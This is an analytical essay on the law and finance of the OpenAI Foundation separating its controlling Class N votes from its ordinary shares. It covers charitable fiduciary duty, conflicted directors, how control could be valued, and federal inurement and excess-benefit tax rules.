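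The third step is Not For Private Gain's argument that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, because it could not buy comparable influence over AGI elsewhere. The group asked readers to imagine a charity for safe nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold that control to pay for other good works. The Foundation is far richer than it was when the group wrote this, but even $275 billion probably could not buy it the right to choose the whole board of another leading AI developer.

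The last step applies *Oberly*. If losing control clearly threatens the purpose, even a vote by independent directors cannot authorise it. A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the letter cites. A charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the charity had to keep operating a hospital, because it held its assets for that purpose and the clinics, however worthy, were a different one.

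### The argument that another body could hold control

A defender of the split would start with the Foundation's certificate, which, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, names a result and does not require the Foundation to control a company. The Queen of Angels articles, by contrast, named an activity, running a hospital. OpenAI's Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it. The original 2015 certificate, which OpenAI filed with California, gave the nonprofit the specific purpose of funding AI research and development, and the nonprofit existed for more than three years before it had a for-profit arm to control.

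The wording does not settle the matter, though. "Ensure" sets a high standard, and a charity with a duty to ensure something cannot give away its best means of doing so and hope that others will use it well. OpenAI also adopted the present purpose in 2020, when the nonprofit already controlled the business, so a court could reasonably interpret the purpose with that structure in mind.

A better reply to the third step is that the April letter opposed exchanging control for money, whereas a split would give control to another body. If that body had the same mission, the public would still have a guardian. Not For Private Gain itself asked that AGI belong to the nonprofit "or a similar entity" with sole responsibility for AGI's responsible use. In a second letter, in May 2025, Not For Private Gain said it would accept a different system of oversight if that system were at least as independent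 and robust as that of the attorneys general.

The second letter also gives a reason to think control is worth less to the mission than it used to be. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the business directly, but a stockholder with most of the votes can only choose and remove directors and approve or reject a few major decisions. Any new directors it chose would normally have the same duty as the old ones to balance the mission against stockholders' returns. The final terms of the restructuring improved on this by putting the mission first on safety and security, as Not For Private Gain's *November Update* records. That rule would still bind the directors if the votes were separated from the shares, but whoever held the votes would have to notice when the directors broke it and be willing to replace them.

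In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers gave two uses for the nonprofit's power over the company. They were to keep the company faithful to the mission and to make sure that charitable funding kept pace with the company's revenue and profits. A vote-holder with the same mission could do the first, but it would be less suited to the second, since a body that makes no grants has little reason to worry about the Foundation's income.

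To show that the nonprofit had not given its assets away, OpenAI's letter described them as "principally" its equity, which suggests that control is a lesser asset. But critics could use the same letter against a split. In it, OpenAI's lawyers quoted former employees who called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard". They also rejected demands for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, saying that no change of control would happen. A split would be a change of control, so the Foundation would have to answer those demands.

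The directors might also face a complaint that they failed to protect the Foundation's assets, because the duty in *Oberly* covers assets as well as goals. A vote-holder that blocked a profitable model could cost the Foundation billions of dollars. The directors could reply that the money exists to serve the mission, and that if the mission required blocking the model, they should have accepted the same loss had they kept the votes.

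On the whole, the objection to giving up control is strong if the new body has weaker duties, and much weaker if it is a charity with the same mission and fewer conflicts of interest. A court would probably accept the board's judgement that such a charity would protect the mission better, if the board had evidence for it. The directors would need to examine who would run the new body, how it would pay for its work and what would happen if it failed. They would also need to explain why adding independent directors to their own board would not be enough.

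If the board gave up control, it would be harder to explain what the Foundation should do next. It could pursue its purpose mainly through grants and advocacy. Not For Private Gain argued that grants for health care, education and science, however useful, do not advance OpenAI's specific purpose. OpenAI maintains that spreading the benefits of AI is part of the mission. At present, the Foundation can also point to its oversight of the company as evidence that it serves the mission. After a split, it would have to rely almost entirely on its grants.

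### Transfer, delegation and abdication

If the Foundation transfers the votes, its directors must choose the recipient carefully, but they are not responsible for every later vote. If it only delegates the votes, the Foundation keeps the shares and lets someone else decide how to vote them, but its directors remain responsible for the results.

Boards routinely delegate, and the 2016 bylaws allow it as long as the board keeps "ultimate direction". The bylaws let committees of directors exercise most of the board's powers, but advisory committees, which can include outsiders, may only make recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee fits these rules because it is a committee of the Foundation's own board. An outside guardian with binding power over Class N would not fit them.

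Delegation becomes abdication when directors agree to accept another person's decisions on a central matter and cannot take the power back. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a contract that entitled a chief executive to large payments if the board unreasonably interfered with his management. The court agreed that directors may not sign away their basic duties, but it held that this contract had not done so because the board could still overrule the executive, even if doing so might be expensive.

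Delaware courts have been more lenient about votes that one company holds in another. *Delegation of Director's Principal Duties Insufficient to Invalidate a Voting Trust*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a dispute over a voting trust in a chain of telephone companies. The trust had cut off the top company's majority stockholders from control of the companies below it. The stockholders complained that the directors had delegated their duties and kept themselves in power. The directors said they wanted to keep management stable while one of the lower companies refinanced. The courts let the trust stand because the stockholders had not shown fraud or abuse.

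This precedent would help the Foundation defend a voting trust, but it concerned a business. A charity's directors also have the special duty to its purpose, and choosing the company's board is one of the Foundation's most important jobs. An irrevocable proxy or a permanent voting contract would be the riskiest choice. The Foundation would still own the votes and have a duty to use them for the mission, but its directors would have promised to follow instructions they might think harmful.

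An outright gift is more drastic but easier to defend, because the new charity receives the duty along with the power. If the Foundation delegated the votes instead, it could reserve the right to take them back when a court or another independent judge found that the vote-holder had seriously betrayed the mission.

### Who could approve a split

In May 2025, OpenAI listed eight independent directors of the nonprofit: Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor. Altman was the ninth director. Summers left that November. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced the appointments of David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. If nobody else has joined or left, the board has ten directors, which matches Not For Private Gain's September count. All of them except Kolter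 also serve on the company's board, and Taylor chairs both boards.

California required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sits on its board but not the company's. Vélez and Vince do not qualify because they joined both boards. The Foundation missed the deadline unless it appointed somebody else after Not For Private Gain's September count.

In *Oberly*, the court counted the two brothers as interested partly because they sat on both boards, which gave them a possible motive to favour Alleghany over the charity. OpenAI's nine shared directors could have a similar motive, since the company would have to negotiate its own terms with the vote-holder. The directors would also be choosing who could dismiss them, and might prefer a body unlikely to do so. Altman's conflict is the clearest, because the company's board decides whether he keeps his job. Any director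 who planned to join the vote-holder's board would also have a conflict.

A court might not treat all nine as interested, especially if the Foundation gave Class N to a charity that none of them had chosen or planned to join. But a careful board would not rely on this. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the disinterested directors can approve a transaction even if they are too few for a quorum. If Kolter were the only disinterested director, he could in theory approve the split alone.

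Since 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporate statute has required a board that wants its protection to use a committee of at least two disinterested directors when most of the board has a conflict. The section does not apply directly to charities, but *Oberly* adopted similar standards for them, so a court might well expect two disinterested directors here. The missing second director therefore matters for a split as well as for the promise to California. With that director and Kolter, the Foundation could form the smallest committee the statute would accept for a business.

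Kolter is not an ideal member either, because a split could move or end the authority of the committee he chairs. The Foundation would do better to appoint several new directors with no ties to the company and let them hire their own lawyers. Critics could still object that conflicted directors chose them, but the attorney general would then have to prove that the split was unlawful. Without a committee of independent directors, the directors could ask a court to approve the split, but they would have to prove that it was fair.

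No outside members would have a vote. The 2016 bylaws let the nonprofit's members vote on any disposal of substantially all its assets, but they make the directors its only members. The 2015 certificate provides for no members. It is unclear whether giving away Class N would count as such a disposal. The Kirby charity exchanged shares that made up most of its wealth, and the court held that this was not such a disposal because the charity's work stayed the same. Giving away Class N would change the Foundation's work a great deal, even though Class N may pay it very little.

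### Donors' claims and Musk v. Altman

The result in *Denckla* depended on Donner having attached no conditions to his gifts. If OpenAI's early donors did attach conditions, whatever their money paid for might fall under the stricter law of trusts, including its rule against handing control to others. Not For Private Gain puts donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by turning the organisation towards profit.

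In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where cases often take a year or more.

The verdict that Musk sued too late would do little to protect a split between the Foundation's votes and shares from legal challenge. His delay concerned past events, and the time limit for challenging a new transfer would normally start with that transfer. His delay also does not bind the attorneys general, who did not bring his case. California's attorney general had earlier refused him permission to sue in the state's name.

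A donor would still have to prove that a gift came with a legal restriction, which is difficult when the evidence is mostly a charity's public statements. Brody (2004) cites a federal case about the March of Dimes, an annual appeal for polio victims. The court refused to treat the campaign's publicity as a limit on how the charity could use the money. OpenAI's early blog posts about its mission might be no more binding. An attorney general would not need to prove that a donor had created a trust, because the nonprofit's 2015 certificate irrevocably dedicates all its property to its stated purposes.

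## Whether control rights are a charitable asset and what they are worth

The certificate's dedication covers the Class N share, because section 159 of the Delaware General Corporation Law treats shares of stock as personal property. A charity must use a share it owns for its purpose, just as it must use a building. Directors who gave the Class N share away would therefore be disposing of a charitable asset, even if the share had never earned any money.

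Class N may well earn almost nothing. Public descriptions cover its votes and vetoes but not its dividends. If it is a single share with the same claim on profits as an ordinary one, its portion of a dividend spread over billions of shares would be trivial. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports a valuation of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, with one figure for equity and another for rights to shares, but none for control. Whoever valued the holdings either gave Class N no value or counted it as part of the equity.

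### Whether control has a cash value

The argument for putting a price on control is that buyers pay for it. Whoever chooses a company's directors can influence who runs it, which suppliers it uses and whether it sells itself to a rival. The consumer group Public Citizen took this view in September 2025, just after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive shares worth $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* described the controlling interest as the nonprofit's most significant asset. It treated the shares as payment for the nonprofit's right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns, so the nonprofit would be owed a further payment if it ever lost control.

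However, the Foundation can use Class N only to advance the mission. It cannot trade its votes for favours, and it may not be able to sell the share. A buyer's gains would also be limited, because the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

How much such limits lower the price depends on whether they would bind the buyer. A developer will pay little for a wildlife charity's meadow if a permanent covenant forbids building there, but will pay the full price of building land if only the charity's own purpose prevents it. The safety rule in the company's certificate is like the covenant, because it binds the directors whoever holds Class N. The Foundation's charitable duty would not bind a private buyer, who might want Class N precisely because it would come without that duty.

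Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist, made a similar point about the 2024 plan in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). Investors could already earn up to 100 times their money under nonprofit control. That control hurt investors, he argued, only when it stopped the company from doing something profitable but bad for humanity, which is when investors should not have control. A high bid for Class N might therefore be a reason not to sell.

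### A low price and a high value to the mission

Control can sell for little and still be the most useful thing the Foundation owns. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), his interview with a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, Rob Wiblin distinguished how much other people would pay for control from the least the nonprofit should accept for it. If the market price is below that minimum, the nonprofit should keep control.

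Wiblin thought control might be priceless to the mission, and Chan Loui agreed. Wiblin pointed out that foundations working on AI safety had found it hard to give away more than a few billion dollars well. If good grants are that scarce, another $50 billion buys much less influence than the first billion did.

But "priceless" overstates the value of control, which is worth less to the mission if the people who hold it can't use it. The same interview raised the possibility that the nonprofit had lost practical control when it failed to remove Altman in 2023. In the Chicago Booth Review discussion with Zingales and Chan Loui, the journalist Bethany McLean doubted that OpenAI could still set the terms for AI when so many competitors were building it. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a journalist's newsletter article from October 2025, suggested that an independent nonprofit with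 $150 billion might serve the mission better by lobbying for binding safeguards on every developer.

These doubts make it easier to defend selling control for enough money. But a split that sends the votes to another charity has to meet a different test: whether the new holder would use them at least as well as the Foundation does. A vote-holder with independent directors might use Class N more effectively than the present board does, so a transfer could raise the share's value to the mission without changing its market price.

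### How a valuer would price control

Valuers usually look for fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to trade and both knew the relevant facts. Nobody has sold anything quite like Class N, so a valuer would have to rely on imperfect comparisons.

Takeovers are the most familiar example of paying for control. A buyer who wants a whole listed company normally pays more than the market price of its shares, and valuers call the excess the control premium. In September 2025, an investor group agreed to pay 25% above the earlier market price for the games company Electronic Arts, and that November Kimberly-Clark agreed to a 46% premium for Kenvue, which makes Tylenol. The prospect of a sale can also raise the share price. In 2002, news that a charitable trust might sell the chocolate maker Hershey lifted its shares by about a quarter.

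A takeover premium overstates the price of votes, however. The buyer of Electronic Arts gets all of its future profits, and Kimberly-Clark expects to save money by combining two businesses. The owner of Class N could choose directors and refuse certain transactions, but it would get almost none of the profits and no savings from combining businesses.

The price gap between a company's voting and non-voting shares is a closer measure of what votes are worth, because the two classes usually have the same claim on profits. Alphabet, Google's parent, has listed shares with one vote and listed shares with none, and in recent years they have usually traded within about 1% of each other. Its founders hold most of the votes through a third class, so other shareholders cannot outvote them. Votes become valuable when they can decide who controls the company. When Skydance took over the film and television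 group Paramount in 2025, it offered $23 for each voting share and $15 for each non-voting share, a gap of 53%.

*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) examined 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. It compared the price per share of each block with the market price after the announcement and expressed the total excess as a percentage of the whole company's equity. The average was 14%, but in the United States it was only about 1%. American law makes it hard for a controller to take company money for itself, so buyers pay less for control. These sales date from the 1990s, and none involved a company like OpenAI, but the method isolates the value of control better than a takeover premium does.

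The remaining approach is to compare the Foundation's wealth with and without control. The market value of its ordinary shares probably includes no control premium, because investors such as those in the March 2026 fundraising were buying shares without control. The Foundation could give up Class N and still hold ordinary shares worth the same, unless the change itself moved the price.

Separating the Foundation's votes from its shares might make the shares more valuable. Obsolete quotes OpenAI's letter to California as saying that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. Aguilar and Bracy likewise warn investors that the Foundation's control is a liability that OpenAI's competitors do not have. If investors agree, they would pay more for a company free of that control. Transferring the votes to a stricter holder could make the shares less valuable.

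### An illustration with a $200 billion stake

Suppose the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth $200 billion and the whole company $850 billion, close to its March 2026 valuation. The Foundation would then own about 23.5% of the company. The table applies three premium rates to each amount. The rates are illustrations, not estimates for OpenAI.

| Premium rate | Applied to the $200 billion stake | Applied to the $850 billion company |
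|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 billion | $17 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $85 billion |
| 30% | $60 billion | $255 billion |

The whole-company figure is 4.25 times as large at any premium rate. If the company is worth *V*, the Foundation owns a fraction *s* of it and the premium rate is *p*, one calculation gives *p* × *s* × *V* and the other gives *p* × *V*, so the gap widens as the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the premium were 30% of the whole company's value, control would be worth more than all of the Foundation's ordinary shares.

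Valuing control as a premium on the Foundation's stake fits a sale of its ordinary shares and Class N together, because the buyer pays extra for each share to get control. In a split, the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares, so the buyer has none to pay extra for. Under this method, the value of control would also fall whenever the Foundation sold ordinary shares, and would reach zero when it had none left, even though Class N would still choose the whole board.

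A premium on the whole company fits Class N better, because its holder controls the whole company. But the rate must then come from studies that measured the value of control as a percentage of a company's total value. Paramount's 53% premium was on voting shares that made up only about 6% of its stock, so it came to roughly 3% of the company's value. The American figure of about 1% from Dyck and Zingales is already a percentage of the whole. For an $850 billion company, 1% to 3% is about $9 billion to $26 billion, which is a more defensible starting range for a private sale of Class N than the $255 billion in the table.

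The range could still be too low, because it leaves out what investors might gain from the end of charitable control. If ending that control raised the company's value by 5%, the Foundation's shares would rise by $10 billion and everyone else's by $32.5 billion. A valuer who looked only at the Foundation's wealth would conclude that it had gained by giving up control, and would miss that other holders had gained more than three times as much.

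How much of that gain the Foundation could claim is uncertain. In the dispute over profit caps, Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the full difference between the company's value with and without the caps. By that reasoning, investors would have to pay $42.5 billion for control in this example. But under *Oberly*, fairness depends on what the asset is worth to the charity, not on what the other side gains. For Class N, that might mean the share's value to the mission, which could justify refusing to sell at any price but would not automatically entitle the Foundation to the investors' gain.

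### What OpenAI's own deals say about the price

During the 2024 negotiations, control and money were part of the same exchange. Wiblin mentioned a reported offer of $37.5 billion in equity, about 24% of the company's $157 billion valuation at the time, and said he had heard that $80 billion might be fairer. In January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 19% of the company at the older valuation, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking.

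In October 2025 the nonprofit kept control and received 26% of the company. It gave up less than it would have under the earlier proposals and received a larger share. Pressure from the attorneys general may explain some of the improvement, but the comparison also suggests that the earlier offers included little or no payment for control.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake cannot be used as a price for its control today. The stake replaced the nonprofit's earlier equity and its right to profits above the caps. The nonprofit also stopped managing the business directly, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown showing whether any of the 26% compensated it for that loss.

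*OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the final deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, that range is $170 billion to $340 billion. Those percentages are typical of whole-company takeovers, so they probably overstate what anyone would pay for Class N alone. They may be a reasonable guess at what full control was worth together with the nonprofit's old powers of management.

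The only known cash offer from outsiders came in February 2025, when Elon Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the bid, and Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk's lawyers told a court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion and preserved the charity's mission. OpenAI later called the bid a sham.

Zingales thought Musk's bid was clever because it set a floor on the price. A board that wanted to accept less from OpenAI's investors would have to explain why Musk's offer was not serious or would harm the mission. Zingales understood that Musk had promised a board that would keep to the nonprofit's purpose. Chan Loui agreed that the directors would at least have to address the offer.

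The bid exceeded the $30 billion figure by about $67 billion, or 20% of the company at the $340 billion valuation and 43% at the $157 billion one. Not all of that difference can be treated as a price for control, because Musk was also bidding for the nonprofit's claim on profits, and he owned a rival AI company that might have gained from OpenAI's technology or from disruption to its plans. The Foundation has since exchanged those profit rights for ordinary shares, so the $97.4 billion bid does not set a minimum value for Class N. But if the Foundation offered control to private buyers for a few million dollars, its directors would struggle to justify that price in light of the bid.

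### What Moelis and the attorneys general examined

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and analysts from the investment bank Moelis to support the state's negotiator. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls Moelis an independent financial adviser and says the review aimed, among other things, to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The announcement does not give a valuation or report what Moelis concluded.

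California's position also depended on a fair price. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General agrees not to object to the restructuring, relying in part on its being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. This reads more like an assumption than the state's own finding. According to another clause, the attorney general relied solely on information and statements that OpenAI had asserted to be true. If OpenAI turned out to have omitted important facts about the price, California could argue that its promise not to object no longer held.

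Aguilar and Bracy complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value, and say that a court or regulator could therefore require OpenAI to give the nonprofit more shares. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which answers part of this complaint, and Moelis's work for Delaware answers another part. But the public has not seen an opinion from any of these advisers with figures that others can check.

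Neither review would settle what control is worth if the votes were separated from the shares. The advisers examined a deal in which the nonprofit kept the power to choose the board, so they did not need to value the loss of that power. The California memorandum also says that it does not determine anyone's rights in other transactions. The Foundation would need a new valuation if it sold Class N. The memorandum lets California hire its own experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review a change of control.

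### When somebody has to pay

A charity can give property to another charity for the same purpose because the public they both serve loses nothing. The Independence Foundation made such a gift in *Denckla*. If the OpenAI Foundation gave Class N to a charity with the same mission, it could likewise charge nothing, whether the share was worth $9 billion or $90 billion to a private buyer.

Charging such a charity for the votes might even defeat the purpose of separating them from the shares. The charity would not have billions of dollars, and anyone who lent or gave it the money might expect influence over how it voted. The Foundation's directors would still want a written estimate of what control was worth, partly to show the attorneys general that they knew what they were giving away.

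If Class N went to a university or another charity with a broader purpose, it would remain charitable property, but the recipient could use it for that broader purpose, such as education in general, unless the terms of the gift tied the votes to the mission. A payment to the Foundation would not fix this, because the votes that control OpenAI would still not be tied to the mission.

Transferring the asset to a non-charitable trust removes it from charity unless the Foundation attaches a charitable restriction that someone can enforce. Without that restriction, the Foundation would have to charge full value. A trust with no income could hardly pay that, so the restriction is the only practical solution.

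A private company or investor would have to pay full value for the control rights, and an underpriced sale to an insider could bring federal penalty taxes. Even full payment would not be enough if the loss of control clearly threatened the mission. The same rules would apply if the company cancelled Class N without replacing it, because the ordinary stockholders would gain the power to choose the board even though nobody had bought anything. If the company paid for that power with new shares, at an agreed price of $60 billion, the Foundation's stake would have to rise from $200 billion to $260 billion. The company would need to issue about 10% more stock, assuming its total value stayed at $850 billion.

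In a voting trust or a proxy, the Foundation keeps a valuable interest in Class N and temporarily gives up the use of its votes. It need not charge for the votes if they go to a guardian that must vote for the mission. If they went to a private party, the Foundation would have to charge something like rent, which would be higher for a longer term and lower if the Foundation could cancel at will.

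The reverse split doesn't require putting a price on control, because the Foundation would keep it. The Foundation would give ordinary shares to another charity, and it could do so for free on the same principle. But that principle applies to the $200 billion as well as the votes, so the new grantmaker would have to spend the money on OpenAI's mission rather than on charitable work in general.

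## Testing the transfer for private benefit

A fair price protects the Foundation's wealth, but federal tax law also limits who may gain when a charity gives something up. If too much of the gain from a split went to private people, the Foundation could lose its tax exemption, and insiders who profited could owe penalty taxes larger than their profit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces these limits through three rules.

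### Inurement, private benefit and excess benefit

Private inurement means that a charity's money or property ends up with an insider, someone who can influence how the charity uses its assets. Section 501(c)(3) forbids it completely. According to the IRS's guide for its examiners, *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), the ban covers almost any use of a charity's assets by an insider, except reasonable pay and deals on terms that strangers would agree to. Giving an insider a valuable share would count, just as giving cash would. A charity can't defend itself by showing that it does excellent work or that it made money on the deal. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Anclote Psychiatric Center, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1998), a hospital lost its exemption because of a sale to insiders at too low a price.

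The limit on private benefit is broader but less strict. It comes from the requirement that a charity operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, and it covers gains to anyone, including outsiders. Courts don't read "exclusively" literally, so a charity may benefit private people if the benefit is incidental. The IRS treats a benefit as incidental only if the charity cannot help the public without it and it is small compared with the public's gain. A group that cleaned up a public lake passed this test, although its work also helped the owners of lakefront homes. Residents who planted trees on their own block failed it because they mainly improved their own property. A gallery that promoted modern art also failed, because it paid artists 90% of the price of each work it sold.

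The third rule, section 4958 of the tax code, taxes the insider rather than the charity. Congress added it in 1996 because until then the IRS could punish inurement only by revoking the charity's exemption, which hurt the people the charity served. The tax applies to an "excess benefit", which is the value of what an insider receives minus the value of what the insider gives in return. Section 4958 covers public charities, while private foundations face separate taxes on self-dealing.

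Section 4958 calls a charity's insiders "disqualified persons". They include anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, close relatives of such people, and corporations in which they hold more than 35% of the votes. Every voting director is automatically included, according to the IRS staff manual *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*. All the Foundation's current directors are therefore disqualified persons, and Larry Summers, a former director, will remain one until November 2030.

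The U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018) sets three tax rates. The disqualified person owes 25% of the excess benefit, and another 200% for failing to correct the transaction in time. A director or officer who knowingly approved the transaction owes 10%, unless the approval was not willful and had a reasonable cause. The 10% tax cannot exceed $20,000 per transaction, however many people approved it.

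### An example with control worth $10 billion

Suppose an appraiser values control of the company at $10 billion, near the bottom of the estimated range based on comparable sales. The Foundation gives the Class N share to a corporation owned by three of the Foundation's directors, who pay nothing and may vote or sell the share as they please. The table compares this gift with a sale to the same corporation for $4 billion.

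| | Insiders pay nothing | Insiders pay $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| First tax, at 25% | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Further tax without correction, at 200% | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| Maximum tax on everyone who approved it | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If several insiders received the benefit, the IRS could collect the whole tax from any one of them. They could avoid the 200% tax by returning the share before the IRS formally notified them of the first tax or assessed it. They would also have to make up any other loss, so that the Foundation was no worse off than if they had dealt with it under "the highest fiduciary standards". If they missed that deadline, they could still avoid the 200% tax by making the correction within a later 90-day period, according to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*. In *Gloria Ononuju v. Commissioner* (2021), a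 U.S. Tax Court judge upheld the tax on an insider of a medical charity but let her correct the transactions and have the tax cancelled.

The cap makes the tax a weak deterrent for directors who approve a bad transfer without profiting from it. A 10 percent tax on $10 billion would be $1 billion, but the cap limits the directors' combined tax to $20,000, far less than the recipients could owe. The directors would usually owe nothing if they had given a lawyer or valuer all the facts and relied on that person's reasoned written opinion.

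They would probably dispute the valuation. In *Caracci v. Commissioner* (2006), a federal appeals court cancelled a family's penalty taxes because the IRS had overvalued the assets the family moved from its home-nursing charities to companies it owned. The regulations presume that a price is fair if disinterested directors approve it in advance, rely on comparable sales and promptly record their reasons. The Foundation would struggle to rely on this presumption for Class N, because nobody has sold a comparable share.

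The terms of the transfer also affect the size of the benefit. If the three directors received the share as trustees, with a duty to vote for the mission and no right to sell, they could not keep its $10 billion market value for themselves. A court might then count only their fees and any other personal gain as the benefit. This is an inference from the statute's reference to an "economic benefit", since no court appears to have applied section 4958 to control of a company alone.

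The IRS could revoke the Foundation's exemption as well as tax the insiders. Under the IRS manual, staff compare the improper benefit with the charity's regular work and consider whether the charity had safeguards, repeated the offence or corrected it. A $10 billion benefit would be up to ten times the Foundation's planned spending for the year from March 2026. Returning the share would help, but it would not be enough by itself to keep the exemption if the Foundation acted only after the IRS had found the problem.

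### Private benefit without insiders

A split could also benefit people with no influence over the Foundation, such as the company's investors. The leading case on benefits to outsiders is the U.S. Tax Court's *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), about a school for campaign managers and other political staff. The school grew out of a training programme run by the National Republican Congressional Committee, whose general counsel incorporated the school. The committee gave the school furniture and computers, and the committee's executive director was one of the school's first three directors. Applicants did not have to name their party, but the graduates who joined 1986 campaigns mostly worked for Republicans.

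The court refused the exemption because the school's work gave Republican candidates and organisations a substantial private benefit, even though teaching is a charitable purpose and the students were not insiders taking the school's money. The IRS had argued that a benefit to third parties may be incidental if it is spread widely, but not if the charity aims it at a particular private group. The school could have helped its case by showing that its graduates worked for candidates of both parties.

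A transfer of the votes can therefore fail the private benefit test even if no Foundation director profits. For example, a vote-holder that consistently chose company directors to suit Microsoft would serve one private interest, even if Microsoft had never had a seat on the Foundation's board. If the vote-holder chose directors to advance the mission and the share price then rose, the gain would reach all stockholders and be much easier to defend as incidental.

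### Charities that give control to business partners

In the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals put their facilities into joint ventures with for-profit chains. The resulting disputes are the closest federal precedents for a charity that gives up control of a business but keeps a share of its profits.

The IRS set out its position in two hypothetical cases in *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). In each, a charity puts its hospital into a limited liability company (LLC) with a for-profit chain, receives a stake equal in value to its contribution and plans to spend its share of the profits on grants.

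The first charity keeps its exemption. It chooses three of the LLC's five board members, and the governing documents put the community's health ahead of the owners' profits. An unrelated firm manages the hospital, and nobody who approved the deal was promised a job or other reward. The second charity chooses only three of six board members, so it can block decisions but not make them alone. Its partner's subsidiary manages the hospital and can renew its own contract, and nothing requires the business to put charity first. This charity loses its exemption, as a later IRS training text confirms, even though it received full value for its hospital. Fair payment therefore does not always protect the exemption of a charity that gives up control.

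Some critics thought the charities had not received a fair price either. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships*, one complained that hospital chains were getting a full owner's control for about half the price of a takeover.

The U.S. Tax Court followed similar reasoning in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999). The charity's only activity was its part in partnerships that ran a surgery centre in California. It chose two of the four managing directors, and a subsidiary of a for-profit chain chose the other two. Another of the chain's companies managed the centre for 6% of gross revenue, under a contract that it could extend to 25 years. The charity had vetoed several proposals to expand the centre's services, but a veto did not let it add services that the community needed or dismiss a manager who put profit first. The court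 found that the charity had "ceded effective control" to private parties and upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt it. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings cover the Foundation's home state, adopted that finding in its 2001 decision in the case.

The last of these cases shows how much the outcome can depend on the facts. St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, put all its hospitals into a partnership with the chain HCA in 1996. According to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*, the charity owned 45.9% and HCA 54.1%, and each chose half the board. The charity could also appoint the chairman and remove the chief executive.

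The charity won in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for trial in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003). The judges accepted that the hospitals did important charitable work but thought it mattered more who controlled them. A court presumes that the partnership serves the business partner's interest in profit if that partner has formal or effective control, and that the work is charitable if the charity keeps control. The judges also worried about St. David's bargaining power, because it had needed the deal to survive financially, while HCA had only wanted to enter a new market.

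In March 2004 a jury found that St. David's had kept enough control to remain exempt. The government did not appeal, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004), and the charity avoided a possible bill of nearly $40 million. An equal share of the board was therefore enough when the charity also had real power over the people running the hospitals.

### Why OpenAI's change to a corporation matters

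In the hospital cases, each charity was treated as carrying on its partnership's work itself. Federal tax law usually treats partners this way, including the members of an LLC taxed as a partnership. So when the hospital charities lost control of their joint businesses, they lost control of their own main activity.

OpenAI's business used to have a similar form. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes a limited partnership that controlled an LLC in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board governed both through another LLC. Unless these businesses had chosen to pay tax as corporations, the law would have treated developing and selling AI as the nonprofit's own activity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 fits this view. In it, the charity lists work on the video model Sora and the release of a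 cheaper reasoning model as its own accomplishments, achieved through control of the for-profit businesses.

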